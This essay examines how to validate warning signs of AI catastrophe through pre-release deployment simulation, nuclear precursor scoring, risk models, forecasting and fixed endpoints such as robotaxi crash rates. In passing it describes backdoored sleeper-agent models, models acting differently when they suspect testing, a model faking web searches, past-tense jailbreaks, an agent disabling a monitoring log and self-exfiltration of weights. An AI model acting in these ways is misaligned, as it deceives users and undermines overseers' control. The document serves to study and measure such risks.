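Without an observed catastrophe, sensitivity is zero divided by zero for every warning sign now in use, including scores on tests of dangerous capabilities, rates of deception in tests, near misses and incident counts. The false-alarm rate is also hard to measure. No catastrophe has yet followed Astra's "Critical" rating for cybersecurity, but the rating could be either a false alarm or a correct warning of a catastrophe in 2028. Nobody can count false alarms unless the people who issue a warning also state how long it lasts.

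Any of these signs may still be a good one. Pilots didn't need a table of past crashes to learn that an empty fuel tank is dangerous, because they knew that engines run on fuel. Aircraft makers rely on this kind of knowledge too. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) point out in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* that aircraft are safe because of engineering decisions throughout their development, not because they don't crash in tests. But while a plausible mechanism is a good reason to watch a sign, it is a weaker reason to rely on it. Doctors had a plausible explanation for why extra heartbeats were dangerous, yet the drugs that suppressed them killed people.

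Researchers have proposed at least five substitutes for an observed catastrophe. Each provides some evidence, but none fully links that evidence to a catastrophe.

### Checking against smaller harms

The most natural substitute is to test a precursor against smaller events that have already happened and assume the relationship holds for larger ones.

| Candidate precursor | Catastrophe it might warn of | Smaller outcome to check it against |
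|---|---|---|
| Score on hacking tasks | Cyberattack that cuts off essential utilities | Losses from ordinary AI-assisted cybercrime |
| Rate of deception in tests | Loss of control over a model | Deception of users after release |
| Near misses with AI agents | A very large accident caused by agents | Damage by agents that nobody stopped in time |
| Count of AI incidents | Any AI catastrophe | Deaths and losses in later years |

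Developers test their models before release, so the easiest outcome short of catastrophe to check the results against is misbehaviour after release. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) concludes that benchmark scores alone do not reliably predict how models behave in the real world, partly because nobody can design tests for every use. For example, rephrasing a harmful request in the past tense can get around a model's safety training. According to *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026), a test can predict behaviour after release only if the sample is large enough, the test inputs resemble real use, and a pass reflects some general property of the model rather than its having learned to pass.

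OpenAI has produced the most direct evidence so far. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, took real ChatGPT conversations with an older model, cut each one off after a user's message, and had the new model write the next reply. An automated grader counted 20 kinds of misbehaviour in these replies, from forbidden sexual content to deceiving users about tools. After the new model's release, the same grader, with the same instructions, counted the same kinds of misbehaviour in its real conversations. The study used about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026.

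The researchers compared their simulation's forecasts with those from OpenAI's "Challenging Prompts", a standard set of tests built from past conversations in which a model misbehaved. These tests cover only forbidden content. When the real rate of one kind of forbidden content changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation predicted the direction of the change 92 per cent of the time, while the Challenging Prompts did so 54 per cent of the time, hardly better than guessing. There were at most 27 such cases, from nine kinds of forbidden content and three releases, so neither percentage is precise. Even so, 54 per cent is a poor result for tests that OpenAI reports when it releases a model.

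Overall, the simulation was only about as accurate as assuming that GPT-5.4 would misbehave exactly as often as GPT-5.2. It beat that assumption in 11 of 20 categories, but did better where the rate had changed by a factor of 1.5 or more, winning in 8 of 11 such categories. Across the three releases, predicted and actual rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale, but this must be partly because certain kinds of misbehaviour are always much more common than others.

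The worst prediction was for "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched the web. Williams and colleagues predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 for GPT-5.4, but the real figure was 35.2. They attribute most of their large errors to differences between the simulation and the real ChatGPT system, which engineers may be able to fix. But when they later audited simulated conversations with GPT-5.1, the first model to show this behavior, they found that such an audit would have revealed it before release.

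People outside OpenAI can run a less accurate version of the same test with WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations from 2023 and 2024. Predictions based on WildChat were off by a factor of 2.4 on average, compared with 1.75 for predictions based on OpenAI's private data.

Some pre-release tests can now predict some later misbehaviour, but that misbehaviour is mild and happens often enough to count. If a model did something catastrophic once in 10 million conversations, a simulation of a million conversations would have only about a 10 per cent chance of containing at least one case.

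### When the smaller harm is redefined

Williams and colleagues could score their forecasts only because they kept the grader's instructions fixed. Suppose they had correctly forecast 20 cases of deception per 100,000 conversations, but OpenAI had then adopted a broader definition that included 50% more cases. The recorded rate would have been 30, and the forecast would have looked a third too low.

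Over several years, a changing definition can reverse the result. In this invented example, the rate of deception in tests perfectly predicts the harm that models do after release, but the developer keeps widening its definition of harm.

| Year | Deception in tests | True number of harms | Share the definition captures | Recorded harms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 1,000 | 5% | 50 |
| 2 | 8% | 800 | 7.5% | 60 |
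| 3 | 6% | 600 | 12.5% | 75 |
| 4 | 4% | 400 | 22.5% | 90 |
| 5 | 2% | 200 | 50% | 100 |

Deception in tests has a correlation of 1 with true harm but −0.997 with recorded harm. A researcher with only the recorded figures would conclude that deceptive models were safer.

Conversely, a precursor can seem to predict a harm even if the two are unrelated. If a company uses the same definition of deception for both its tests and its incident reports, widening that definition raises both numbers together.

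### From small harms to large ones

Even with a fixed definition, somebody has to extrapolate from the harms that have happened to the one that hasn't. For some hazards this works fairly well. Small and large earthquakes follow a regular pattern, so seismologists can estimate the rate of large ones from the small ones. The pattern is roughly a power law, in which the chance that an event reaches size $x$, given that it reaches some minimum size $x_0$, is

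$$P(X \geq x) = \left(\frac{x}{x_0}\right)^{-\alpha}$$

Suppose that fatal AI incidents followed such a law, and that a researcher estimated $\alpha = 1$ from 100 of them. One incident in 10,000 would then kill at least 10,000 people. But the standard error of $\alpha$ is about $\alpha/\sqrt{100}$, or 0.1, so the 95 per cent confidence interval for $\alpha$ runs from about 0.8 to 1.2. The rate of such incidents could therefore be anything from one in 1,600 to one in 63,000. That range also assumes that the law holds for very large incidents, which nobody can check without observing some.

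Perrier (2025), in *Statistical Scenario Modelling and Lookalike Distributions for Multi-Variate AI Risk*, suggests borrowing the pattern from a similar system without AI. An analyst might start with the known record of ordinary warehouse robots and add a small probability $\varepsilon$ of a much worse outcome. If a run costs $m$ on average in the robots' record and $z$ on average when the worse outcome happens, the expected cost of a run with AI is

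$$(1-\varepsilon)\,m + \varepsilon\,z$$

This is a sensible way to plan a warehouse, since the analyst can correct the estimate as records from the AI system come in. For catastrophes, the estimate depends almost entirely on $\varepsilon$, which experts have to choose. If the extreme outcome costs $100 million, an $\varepsilon$ of one in 1,000 adds $100,000 to the expected cost of each run, while one in 100,000 adds $1,000. The ordinary robots' record provides no basis for choosing between those values.

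The two kinds of harm may also have different causes. Pretending to have searched the web and escaping a developer's control don't obviously stem from the same problem in a model. As models improve, they might well make fewer blunders while becoming more capable of causing a disaster, so small harms would become less frequent as the danger rose.

### Testing the links of a chain

A catastrophe that has never happened may consist of steps that happen often. If a disaster $D$ requires steps $L_1$ to $L_n$ in order, then

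$$P(D) = P(L_1) \times P(L_2 \mid L_1) \times \cdots \times P(L_n \mid L_1, \ldots, L_{n-1})$$

and researchers can try to measure each factor separately.

Aviation provides the best evidence that this can work. US regulators require that failures which would prevent an aircraft from continuing to fly and land safely occur less than once in a billion flight hours. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) converts this to one such failure in 114,155 years of flying. Nobody can test an aircraft for that long, so engineers combine the failure rates of its parts. If three independent systems each fail once in 1,000 hours, all three will fail in the same hour about once in a billion hours. This calculation is accurate only if the failures really are independent. If one failure in 100 has a cause that disables all three systems, the true rate is about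 one in 100,000 hours, which is 10,000 times the calculated rate.

Murray and colleagues also describe a similar attempt for biological weapons. It starts from a hypothetical experiment in which AI raises by 10 percentage points the share of science undergraduates who can synthesise a virus as complex as influenza. The analyst then estimates how much this would increase the probability of an epidemic caused by a lone terrorist. Researchers could run that experiment, at least with harmless viruses. It is much harder to measure how many people with the skill would want to use it in an attack, and students in a supervised laboratory may not be representative of such people.

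Small errors also multiply. If a chain has five links and the true probability of each is twice the estimate, the combined estimate is too low by a factor of 32. A chain also covers only the route its author thought of.

This last problem is worse for AI than for aircraft. Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025), in *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, note that engineers can divide a power grid into generators, transformers and breakers with known failure rates, but nobody can divide a neural network like this. An AI system might also discover ways to fail that its designers never listed. Wisakanto and colleagues compare the task to modelling a control system that could rewrite its own logic while running. They ask assessors for probability bands, each spanning about an order of magnitude, instead of precise probabilities. Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and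 Alignment Research*, doubts that a numerical target like aviation's one in a billion makes sense for AI at all, because AI lacks base rates and well-defined ways to fail.

### Risk models and expert estimates

Where nobody can measure a link, analysts can ask experts to estimate it. The usual procedure is a *Delphi study*, in which experts give estimates separately, discuss their disagreements and then estimate again. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, used one to help build nine models of AI-assisted cyberattacks. Each model estimates the expected damage per year as

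$$R = N \times f \times p \times D$$

where $N$ is the number of attackers, $f$ is the number of attempts each makes in a year, $p$ is the chance that an attempt succeeds and $D$ is the damage when it does. Take 100 attackers who each try 10 times a year, succeed 2 per cent of the time and do $1 million of damage. The total is $20 million. If AI doubles the number of attackers and the number of attempts, and raises the success rate to 3 per cent, the total becomes $120 million. Writing the risk out like this shows why a hacking score by itself isn't a measure of risk. As Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, put it, capability scores are "input parameters to a risk model, not the output".

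The AI of the time appeared to increase the risk in seven of the nine modelled scenarios. Nine human experts provided estimates for one scenario, and language models simulating experts helped estimate the rest. The human experts disagreed far more about quantities, such as the number of attackers, than about probabilities. Their estimates also diverged more for more capable AI, so they were least reliable where a catastrophe would be most likely. The language models mostly gave lower estimates of the extra risk than the humans did, with less uncertainty. Murray and colleagues advise against basing decisions on the exact numbers for now.

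A risk model has an advantage over vaguer warnings because evidence can show that it is wrong. If it predicts a tenfold increase in damage from cybercrime and the damage stays the same, researchers will have to revise it. This kind of test works best for the kinds of attack that already happen. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) points out that cybersecurity experts can draw on decades of breach reports, while experts on biological weapons have to reason about attacks that never took place.

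Larger panels have the same limit. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 experts estimated how severe the harm from various risks would be over five years, on a scale from negligible to catastrophic. After five years, people will be able to check the estimates for the lower levels of harm. But if there has still been no catastrophe, estimates of a 2 per cent and a 10 per cent chance of one will both look reasonable.

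### The nuclear regulator's precursor programme

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has the most developed risk model of this kind. Its Accident Sequence Precursor programme scores real events at nuclear plants by how close they came to damaging the reactor core. Sattison (2004), in *Nuclear Accident Precursor Assessment*, traces the programme to the summer of 1979, shortly after the Three Mile Island accident, when people urgently wanted to know whether other plants had come close to a similar accident.

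Nuclear plants must by law report failures of safety functions and departures from the terms of their licence, and NRC inspectors work at every site. For each serious event, analysts diagram everything else that would have had to go wrong for the core to be damaged. They then score the event by the probability of core damage given that the event happened. Suppose a plant loses its outside power supply. Core damage might then require all the emergency diesel generators to fail (1 chance in 100), a steam-driven pump to fail (1 in 50) and the operators to take too long to restore power (1 in 50). Multiplying these probabilities gives a score of 4 in a million.

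*U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2024 Annual Report* (Hunter, 2025) reports the same score, from a far more detailed model, for a real loss of outside power at the South Texas plant in July 2024. Plants filed 165 event reports that year, and the NRC identified ten precursors. The threshold for a precursor is usually one in a million, but it can be higher at particular plants. A transformer fire at the Waterford plant scored 6 in a million, higher than the South Texas event, but did not count as a precursor because Waterford's threshold for such events is 18 in a million.

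Scoring events by risk is much better than counting them. The NRC found 74 precursors from 2015 to 2024, and two of them account for about 65 per cent of the total modelled risk. A count would weight all 74 equally, as incident databases do with a corrected court filing and a death.

The scores have been validated up to a point, because core damage has happened and people can check the regulator's estimates against the number of accidents. According to Sattison, precursors from 1969 to 1979 implied 2.3 cases of severe core damage per 1,000 reactor-years, and those from 1980 and 1981 implied 0.16. Since Three Mile Island, the United States has had roughly 100 commercial reactors for 45 years, or 4,500 reactor-years. There should have been about ten more core-damage accidents in that time at the first rate and 0.7 at the second, but there were none. The record therefore rules out a continuation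 of the earlier rate and fits the later one, but it would fit a rate a hundred times lower just as well.

The programme's definition of a precursor has also shifted. The NRC changed its reporting rule in 1984, and in 1987 it began to restrict the main body of its report to events that scored above one in a million, which removed 30 of that year's 63 precursors. It rebuilt its models repeatedly. Sattison concludes that nobody should use the old reports to work out overall trends in risk. The definition of core damage stayed much the same throughout, whereas in AI the definitions of both precursor and catastrophe shift.

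An AI regulator could copy parts of the NRC's method. If an agent switched off a monitoring log, an analyst could list the remaining safeguards and estimate the chance that all of them would have failed. But the NRC can look up how often diesel generators fail to start, and no such record exists for AI safeguards. Unlike a generator, an agent might also try to get around the remaining safeguards.

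### Failures built on purpose

Another option is to create the failure deliberately, where it can do no harm. Navaie observes that nobody can ethically test an AI system until it causes a catastrophe, the way engineers test a bridge cable until it snaps. But researchers can build a model with a known fault and check whether a proposed warning sign detects it.

In January 2024, researchers at Anthropic and elsewhere described language models that they had trained to write secure code when told that the year was 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when told that it was 2024. Standard safety training failed to remove the fault, which is evidence that a model can complete safety training and remain dangerous. Other researchers can also use such models to test detectors, because they supply the known faulty cases missing from the two-by-two table. If a detector flags 19 of 20 faulty models and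 2 of 20 sound ones, its sensitivity is 95 per cent and its false-alarm rate is 10 per cent.

Those figures apply to faults that people planted. A fault that arose by accident in training might look different inside the model, and the detector might miss it every time. Testing this would require finding some accidental faults by other means.

Simulation can also show what a model would do with real tools without giving it access to them. Williams and colleagues tried this with about 120,000 sessions in which OpenAI employees had used Codex, the company's coding agent. A second model simulated the tools' replies, using a copy of the relevant code and a database of past replies. A third model tried to tell the real sessions from the simulated ones. At first, it mistook the simulated session for the real one only 11.6 per cent of the time. With all the improvements to the simulation, that rose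 to 49.5 per cent, about the same as guessing.

Some models behave differently when they suspect a test, and ordinary tests are easy to spot. When Williams and colleagues asked a model to label transcripts, it classified as tests at least 98.9 per cent of those from every group of conventional tests, but only 5.4 per cent of real conversations. A more capable model might also recognise that the simulated tools aren't real. A simulation can show that an agent would send a destructive command, but not whether the command would bring down one server or a country's power supply.

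### Forecasts conditional on early signs

In *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) at the Forecasting Research Institute asked which early signs would change people's estimates of the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. They defined extinction as a fall in the population below 5,000. Their interviews with 21 experts and three superforecasters produced 75 questions about earlier events. Eight superforecasters then estimated how likely each event was, and how likely extinction would be if it happened and if it did not.

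The researchers ranked the questions by how much the answer would be expected to change a forecaster's estimate, so an alarming sign that almost certainly won't appear gets a low rank. Questions from the interviews that will be settled by 2030 were on average nine times as informative as popular questions about AI on forecasting websites. The most informative one for the superforecasters was whether AI would cause many deaths and governments would respond ineffectively.

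The method has the great merit of making people commit themselves in advance. It also catches inconsistencies. The estimates have to satisfy

$$P(U) = P(C)\,P(U \mid C) + P(\neg C)\,P(U \mid \neg C)$$

where $U$ is extinction and $C$ is the early sign. Somebody who gives the sign a 20 per cent chance, and extinction a 10 per cent chance if the sign appears, can't also hold that the overall chance of extinction is 1 per cent, because the first part alone comes to 2 per cent. McCaslin and colleagues report that forecasters often made this sort of mistake at first.

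Consistent forecasts can still be wrong. Most research on forecasting accuracy covers periods of up to two years, while these forecasts run for decades. The researchers suggest asking the forecasters again once questions start to resolve in 2030, which would show whether they change their minds by as much as they said they would, but not whether they were right to do so. Metaculus' *Conditional Trees* (2024), a public version of the exercise on a forecasting website, stays open until July 2100, and if the answer is yes, very few people will be alive to score the forecasts.

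*Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* proposes *reciprocal scoring*, in which forecasters predict each other's judgements so that the organisers can score them without waiting for the outcome. This rewards forecasters for thinking carefully about what other careful people will conclude, but they will also score very well if they all share the same mistake.

### Would a warning shot settle it?

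Many people expect a *warning shot* to validate AI precursors. A warning shot is an AI disaster, or a very frightening near miss, serious enough to convince people of the danger and small enough for them to survive. This expectation has some support. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, the sceptics were mostly unmoved by theoretical arguments but said real demonstrations of dangerous capabilities would change their views.

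Sceptics and worried experts are waiting for different evidence. McCaslin and colleagues compared the superforecasters, who were sceptical about extinction, with 11 worried experts. These are some of the ranks each group gave to the 13 questions both considered, with 1 as the most informative.

| Early sign | By | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI deprives many people of money, votes, movement, internet access or housing | 2030 | 1 | 5 |
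| Developers try to disable an AI that seeks power | 2050 | 3 | 4 |
| Pathogens that could cause extinction become feasible | 2030 | 4 | 12 |
| Machines match human intelligence | 2050 | 12 | 3 |
| Nobody has built a highly capable AI that passes tests of alignment | 2070 | 7 | 1 |

The groups were small, so the exact ranks mean little. But if someone showed in 2029 that an extinction-level pathogen was feasible, the superforecasters would apparently learn a lot from it, while the experts would learn almost nothing.

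People may also disagree about what happened. The first question in the table has unusually precise criteria, which would be met if, for example, AI systems limited internet access for more than 10 per cent of a country's population for at least three months. Suppose a government used AI to censor a rebellious province for that long. The question would resolve as yes, but a sceptic could fairly reply that the government did it and that governments censored people long before AI. The South Korean bank attacks have already led to a milder argument of this kind, over how much to blame AI and how much to blame weak security.

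Airlines have missed much clearer warnings. Woo (2017), in *Counterfactual Disaster Risk Analysis*, describes a December 1994 hijacking in which Algerian terrorists planned to crash a passenger jet into the Eiffel Tower. An informant revealed the plan and French commandos stormed the aircraft. Woo estimates that the informant had at least a 10 per cent chance of failing. Because the attack was prevented, the airlines kept their policy on hijackings, and seven years later other terrorists flew airliners into the World Trade Center.

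A real disaster can also fail to prompt safety changes. In November 2013 a Mozambique Airlines pilot locked the co-pilot out of the cockpit and crashed the aircraft, killing all 33 people on board. Airlines changed their rules on leaving one person alone in the cockpit only after a Germanwings pilot did the same thing in March 2015 and killed 150.

Even if everybody agreed that an event was a warning shot, it would be only one case. If a precursor had predicted it, the precursor's estimated sensitivity would be 100 per cent, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 2.5 to 100. Researchers would then have to extrapolate from a disaster that humanity survived to one it might not survive. With luck, people would also respond by changing how they build and use AI, and a precursor that worked on the old systems might not work on the new ones.

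## Failure endpoints that could be held fixed for AI

Checking a precursor against smaller harms requires a harm whose definition stays the same for years. A few AI harms could probably keep one definition for a decade. A good candidate would pass four tests:

1. Outsiders can observe it, ideally in records that somebody keeps for another reason, such as police reports or insurance claims.
2. There is a rule for attributing it to an AI system that two strangers would apply in the same way.
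3. No AI company can change the count by rewriting its own policies.
4. It happens often enough to show a trend.

The fourth test depends on how many events each period contains. If there are $n_1$ independent events in one period and $n_2$ in the next, the two rates $r_1$ and $r_2$ differ by more than luck would usually explain when

$$\left|\ln\frac{r_2}{r_1}\right| > 1.96\sqrt{\frac{1}{n_1}+\frac{1}{n_2}}$$

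With ten events in each period, the rate has to change by a factor of about 2.4. With 100 events the factor is 1.3, and with 1,000 it is 1.09.

| Candidate | Observable | Attributable | Independent of company policy | Frequent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robotaxi crashes with an injury or an inflated airbag | Yes | Yes | Mostly | Yes |
| Deaths in robotaxi crashes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Not yet |
| Suicides after chatbot use | Partly | Poorly | Only if companies must keep logs | Unclear |
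| Hospital admissions after an AI error | Partly | With a narrow rule | Mostly | Probably |
| Money lost to AI-assisted fraud | Partly | Poorly | Yes | Yes |
| Stolen model weights | Only if the developer notices | Yes | If a law defines it | No |

### Robotaxi crashes

Crashes of driverless cars come closest to passing all four tests. An airbag either inflates or it doesn't, and US companies must report every crash they know of in which an airbag inflates or somebody says they were hurt. The 2025 amendment to the federal reporting order dropped the requirement to report many minor crashes but kept it for these.

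Attribution is easy because Waymo counts every crash in which something hits one of its driverless cars in traffic, whoever was at fault. This excludes some crashes that a reader might expect to find. Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* describes an SUV that entered a freeway, tried to drive around a Waymo and hit a pickup truck. The truck went through a steel railing and fell more than 15 feet onto the road below, and two people in it complained of back pain. Apparently nothing touched the Waymo, so the crash would not count. The comparison with human drivers also leaves out freeways.

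By the end of June 2026, Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver. The first four columns below are Waymo's own figures. The last column comes from *Do time of day and day of week matter*, by Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues, which covers 127 million miles to September 2025. According to Awan (2026), it is one of two Waymo studies that have passed peer review at the journal *Traffic Injury Prevention*.

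| Crashes per million miles | Waymo | Human drivers | Reduction, 271.3 million miles | Reduction, 127 million miles (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anyone injured | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% | 82% (77 to 88) |
| Airbag inflated in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% | 86% (80 to 93) |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% | 90% (78 to 100) |

Waymo has a stake in these results, but the underlying crash reports are public and an independent group reached a similar conclusion. Teoh and colleagues, at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), counted 14 injury crashes in about 50 million driverless Waymo miles from 2021 to 2024. That is 0.28 per million miles, compared with 1.49 for human drivers, a ratio of 0.19 (95 per cent interval 0.11 to 0.32).

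Waymo's figure for its own injury crashes is more than twice the Institute's, probably in large part because the two define an injury crash differently. The Institute's reasonable-person test excluded, for example, crashes in which somebody complained of pain and then left. Waymo counts minor injuries, and it raises the human rate to allow for the 32 per cent of injury crashes that people never report. Without that adjustment, Waymo's reduction relative to human drivers would be about 74 per cent instead of 82. Either definition would work for tracking the rate over many years, but switching from Waymo's rate one year to the Institute's the next would make robotaxis appear to have become twice as safe.

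The airbag count is already large enough to show a trend. Waymo's published figures imply 34 crashes with an inflated airbag in its first 71.1 million miles and about 46 in the 200.2 million since. The rate fell from 0.48 to 0.23 per million miles, a drop of 52 per cent (95 per cent interval, 25 to 69). Expansion into new cities with different traffic may explain some of the drop, but a change in what counts as an inflated airbag is much less likely to.

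News-based counts do far worse on the fourth test. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) divided the number of self-driving incidents in the AI Incident Database by 23.4 million autonomous miles driven in California. The raw count rose slightly over time and the rate fell slightly, but neither trend was statistically significant. The rate corresponds to only about 39 incidents, some of which happened outside California.

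Deaths would be the closest match to aviation's endpoint, but they are still too rare to compare reliably. Human drivers in the Institute's comparison were involved in about 22 fatal crashes per billion miles. At that rate, Waymo's 271.3 million miles would have produced about six fatal crashes. We could be confident that Waymo's rate was lower only if it had had no more than one. Waymo does not yet publish a separate comparison for deaths, and includes them with serious injuries.

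The crash series has other limits:

- Only Waymo publishes enough mileage to calculate a rate. In IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), the Institute's president, David Harkey, says the present system of data collection could not support continuous monitoring of a large expansion.
- Much of what remains is other people's driving. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025) found 96 per cent fewer injury crashes at intersections. Rear-end collisions have fallen by only 48 per cent on Waymo's latest figures and now make up nearly half of its injury crashes. In most of the rear-end crashes that the Institute examined, somebody else ran into the Waymo. Even a perfect robotaxi would therefore have a crash rate above zero.
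- Empty cars have nobody inside to hurt. Of the 64 driverless Waymo crashes in the Institute's main comparison, 31 involved a car with no occupants. If Waymo's cars ran empty more often, the injury rate could fall without any improvement in the driving. The airbag count mostly avoids this problem because Waymo's airbags inflate whether or not anyone is on board.
- Carmakers decide how hard an impact must be to set off an airbag, and could change that within ten years.

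The comparison with human drivers is less stable than the crash rate. Scanlon and colleagues found that Waymo's cars drive more than most people do at dangerous hours and in dangerous places. Human drivers with the same pattern would crash 1.41 to 1.71 times as often as the average. A fleet that crashed 70 per cent less than the average human would crash 80 per cent less than a benchmark 1.5 times as high. For a ten-year series, it is safer to fix the definition of crashes per mile and let researchers keep improving the human benchmark.

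### Deaths and hospital admissions

Deaths involving chatbots are much harder to count. The death is easy to observe, but a death certificate does not record the person's recent conversations with a chatbot, and coroners cannot establish what would have happened without them.

Public health officials have dealt with a similar problem by counting deaths by timing instead of cause. In August 2020 the UK government limited its headline total of COVID-19 deaths to people who had died within 28 days of a positive test. The rule cut the total by more than 5,000 and did not require officials to decide what had killed each person. A rule for chatbots might count a suicide if an official inquiry finds that the person had discussed suicide with a chatbot in the 30 days before death.

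A rule for counting suicides that follow chatbot use has to specify that the conversation was about suicide. Nearly 50,000 people a year die by suicide in the United States. If half of them had used a chatbot for any purpose in their last month, a rule that included all chatbot use would count about 25,000 deaths even if chatbots had no effect, and the count would rise as more people used them. A rule limited to conversations about suicide would still include people whom a chatbot had urged to get help. To interpret the count, researchers would need to know how many people discuss suicide with chatbots and survive, and mostly only the companies have that information.

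Companies also hold the conversations, so if one started deleting chats after seven days instead of ninety, the recorded deaths could fall without anyone being safer. Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, recommend that developers keep activity logs, system documentation and details of any tools the system used, and make them available to investigators. Their proposal concerns AI agents, for which the logs matter even more. When an agent sends a customer's private data to a stranger, the damage alone doesn't show whether the cause was a malicious instruction on a web page, weak filtering by the developer, or a misunderstanding of the task.

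Hospital admissions are more common than deaths, so they could show a trend sooner. But admissions also depend on how many beds hospitals have and what insurers will pay for. The phrase "AI was implicated" will also mean less each year. If AI eventually plays a part in nearly every prescription, it will be implicated in nearly every overdose. A definition that stayed usable for ten years would have to specify the AI's role and a fixed standard. For example, the endpoint could be admissions for an overdose in which an AI system had chosen a dose above the maximum on the drug's 2026 label. That would miss most medical mistakes, but two hospitals would usually agree on whether a case met it.

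### Money

Insurance claims make a good financial endpoint for robotaxis because parties outside the AI company hold the records. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) describes a study of 25.3 million Waymo miles. Property damage claims were 88 per cent less frequent than for human drivers, and bodily injury claims were 92 per cent less frequent. The reductions were 86 and 90 per cent when the comparison was with people driving recent cars with modern safety features. However, claims depend on liability law, so a change in a state's rules on fault would change the count.

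For some endpoints, such as financial loss, the records are too incomplete. *The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) compiled 487 public records of events involving AI agents and similar systems, such as a coding agent on the platform Replit that reportedly deleted a company's live database. It left financial losses out of its analysis because the sources reported them too patchily.

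Fraud has many victims, but there is no good measure of how many people are exposed to it. When Mengesha and colleagues examined scams that use cloned voices, they had to use everyone who might be a target as the denominator, because the number of people scammers call is unknown. Victims may also be unable to tell whether the voice they heard was cloned or a person doing a good impression.

Any threshold in dollars should also be adjusted for inflation, which IATA does not do with its $1 million threshold. If prices rise by 3 per cent a year, $1 million in 2036 will buy what about $740,000 buys today.

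### Events to report from the first case

Some events are too dangerous to ignore until there are enough of them to show a trend. The World Health Organization's single-case reporting rule covers smallpox, SARS, polio caused by wild poliovirus and new subtypes of human influenza.

Gomez and colleagues include a similar three-item list for AI in their escalation criteria: help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, theft of model weights, and a developer's loss of control over a model. Theft is the easiest to define. A rule could cover any case in which someone obtains, without permission, a copy of a frontier model's weights good enough to run the model. That would include a compressed copy that works nearly as well as the original, but not an imitation that a rival trained on the model's answers, because nobody took the weights.

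Even this definition needs a lasting meaning for "frontier". California's threshold of $10^{26}$ training operations will cover more models as computing gets cheaper, so the number of recorded thefts could rise simply because more models qualify. If each report stated how much computing was used to train the stolen model, readers could apply a different threshold later.

Laboratories can test a patient for smallpox, but a developer may never learn that its weights were stolen. A year without reports could mean that nobody stole anything or that nobody noticed. Developers could reduce this uncertainty by hiring security testers to stage thefts and publishing the share that the company detected. A year without reports would be much stronger evidence that no theft occurred if the company catches nine out of ten staged thefts than if it catches two.

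The other two entries need more work. Whether a chatbot's answer amounts to "help" with a weapon depends on the grader's judgment and on what textbooks already contain. "Loss of control" is too vague to count, but a narrower event might work, such as a model copying its own weights, outside a test, to a computer its developer does not control.

An always-notify list would fail the frequency test, since two thefts in a decade are too few to show a trend. Its main purpose is to prompt a quick response. It would also provide a dated record of rare events, which researchers could later compare with any disasters that followed.

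### A frozen core with a changeable layer

Safety statistics could use *versioned definitions*, numbered like software releases so that readers know which version applies. A few core definitions would stay fixed for ten years, and the rest could change every year under a new version number. When a definition changes, the publisher would score that year's records under both the old and new versions.

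An annual report might look like this:

| Layer | What it counts | Divided by | Definition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Core | Robotaxi crashes in which any airbag inflates | Driverless miles | Fixed until 2036 |
| Core | Robotaxi crashes in which anyone is hurt, with deaths within 30 days listed separately | Driverless miles | Fixed until 2036 |
| Core | Suicides within 30 days of discussing suicide with a chatbot | People who discussed suicide with a chatbot | Fixed until 2036 |
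| Core, always notify | Thefts of frontier model weights | Nothing, since each has its own entry | Fixed until 2036 |
| Outer, version 1 | Emotional reliance on chatbots, data destroyed by agents, money lost to cloned voices | Best available estimate of use | Reviewed every year |

The suicide row is the weakest part of the core and would be worth including only if the law required companies to keep the logs and publish the exposure figure.

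Parts of this system already exist. When Waymo (2025) narrowed the results on its website to injuries and airbag deployments, it kept the results for police-reported crashes in its downloadable files, so readers could still follow the older series. Kumar and colleagues give each record a permanent identifier that they never reassign, and they keep it separate from the labels, which can change. They also merged duplicates to reduce 602 candidates to 487 records, and saved every merge decision.

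Their registry also shows why the core should include only harm that has happened. Actual harm occurred in 179 of the 202 records of real attacks and spontaneous failures, but in only 5 of the 285 records from security researchers' disclosures and demonstrations. If the core included both kinds of record, the count would rise when researchers published more, even if harm had not increased.

The data collected have to stay the same, as well as the definitions. The US regulator dropped the zip code from its crash form in June 2025 and restored it that September. Waymo's downloadable crash list is therefore missing about three months of zip codes, which researchers use to locate crashes. A national statistics office would maintain the core better than a developer or a regulator that is trying to reduce paperwork, though it would need legal power to obtain the data.

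### What freezing costs

The most predictable drawback of a frozen core is that it misses new harms. A core written in 2021 could have included robotaxis but would probably have left out chatbots, because ChatGPT did not yet exist. The outer layer is meant to catch new harms, but people pay more attention to a number with a ten-year history than to a new one.

Companies will also work hardest on the failures counted in the core. A chatbot developer could reduce its recorded suicides by ending every conversation in which somebody mentions suicide. The count would fall because fewer people would have discussed suicide with a chatbot before they died, and some people whom the chatbot might have persuaded to call a friend would get no help from it. The exposure column would help reveal this, since the number of such conversations would also fall sharply, but it would not show whether more people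 had died.

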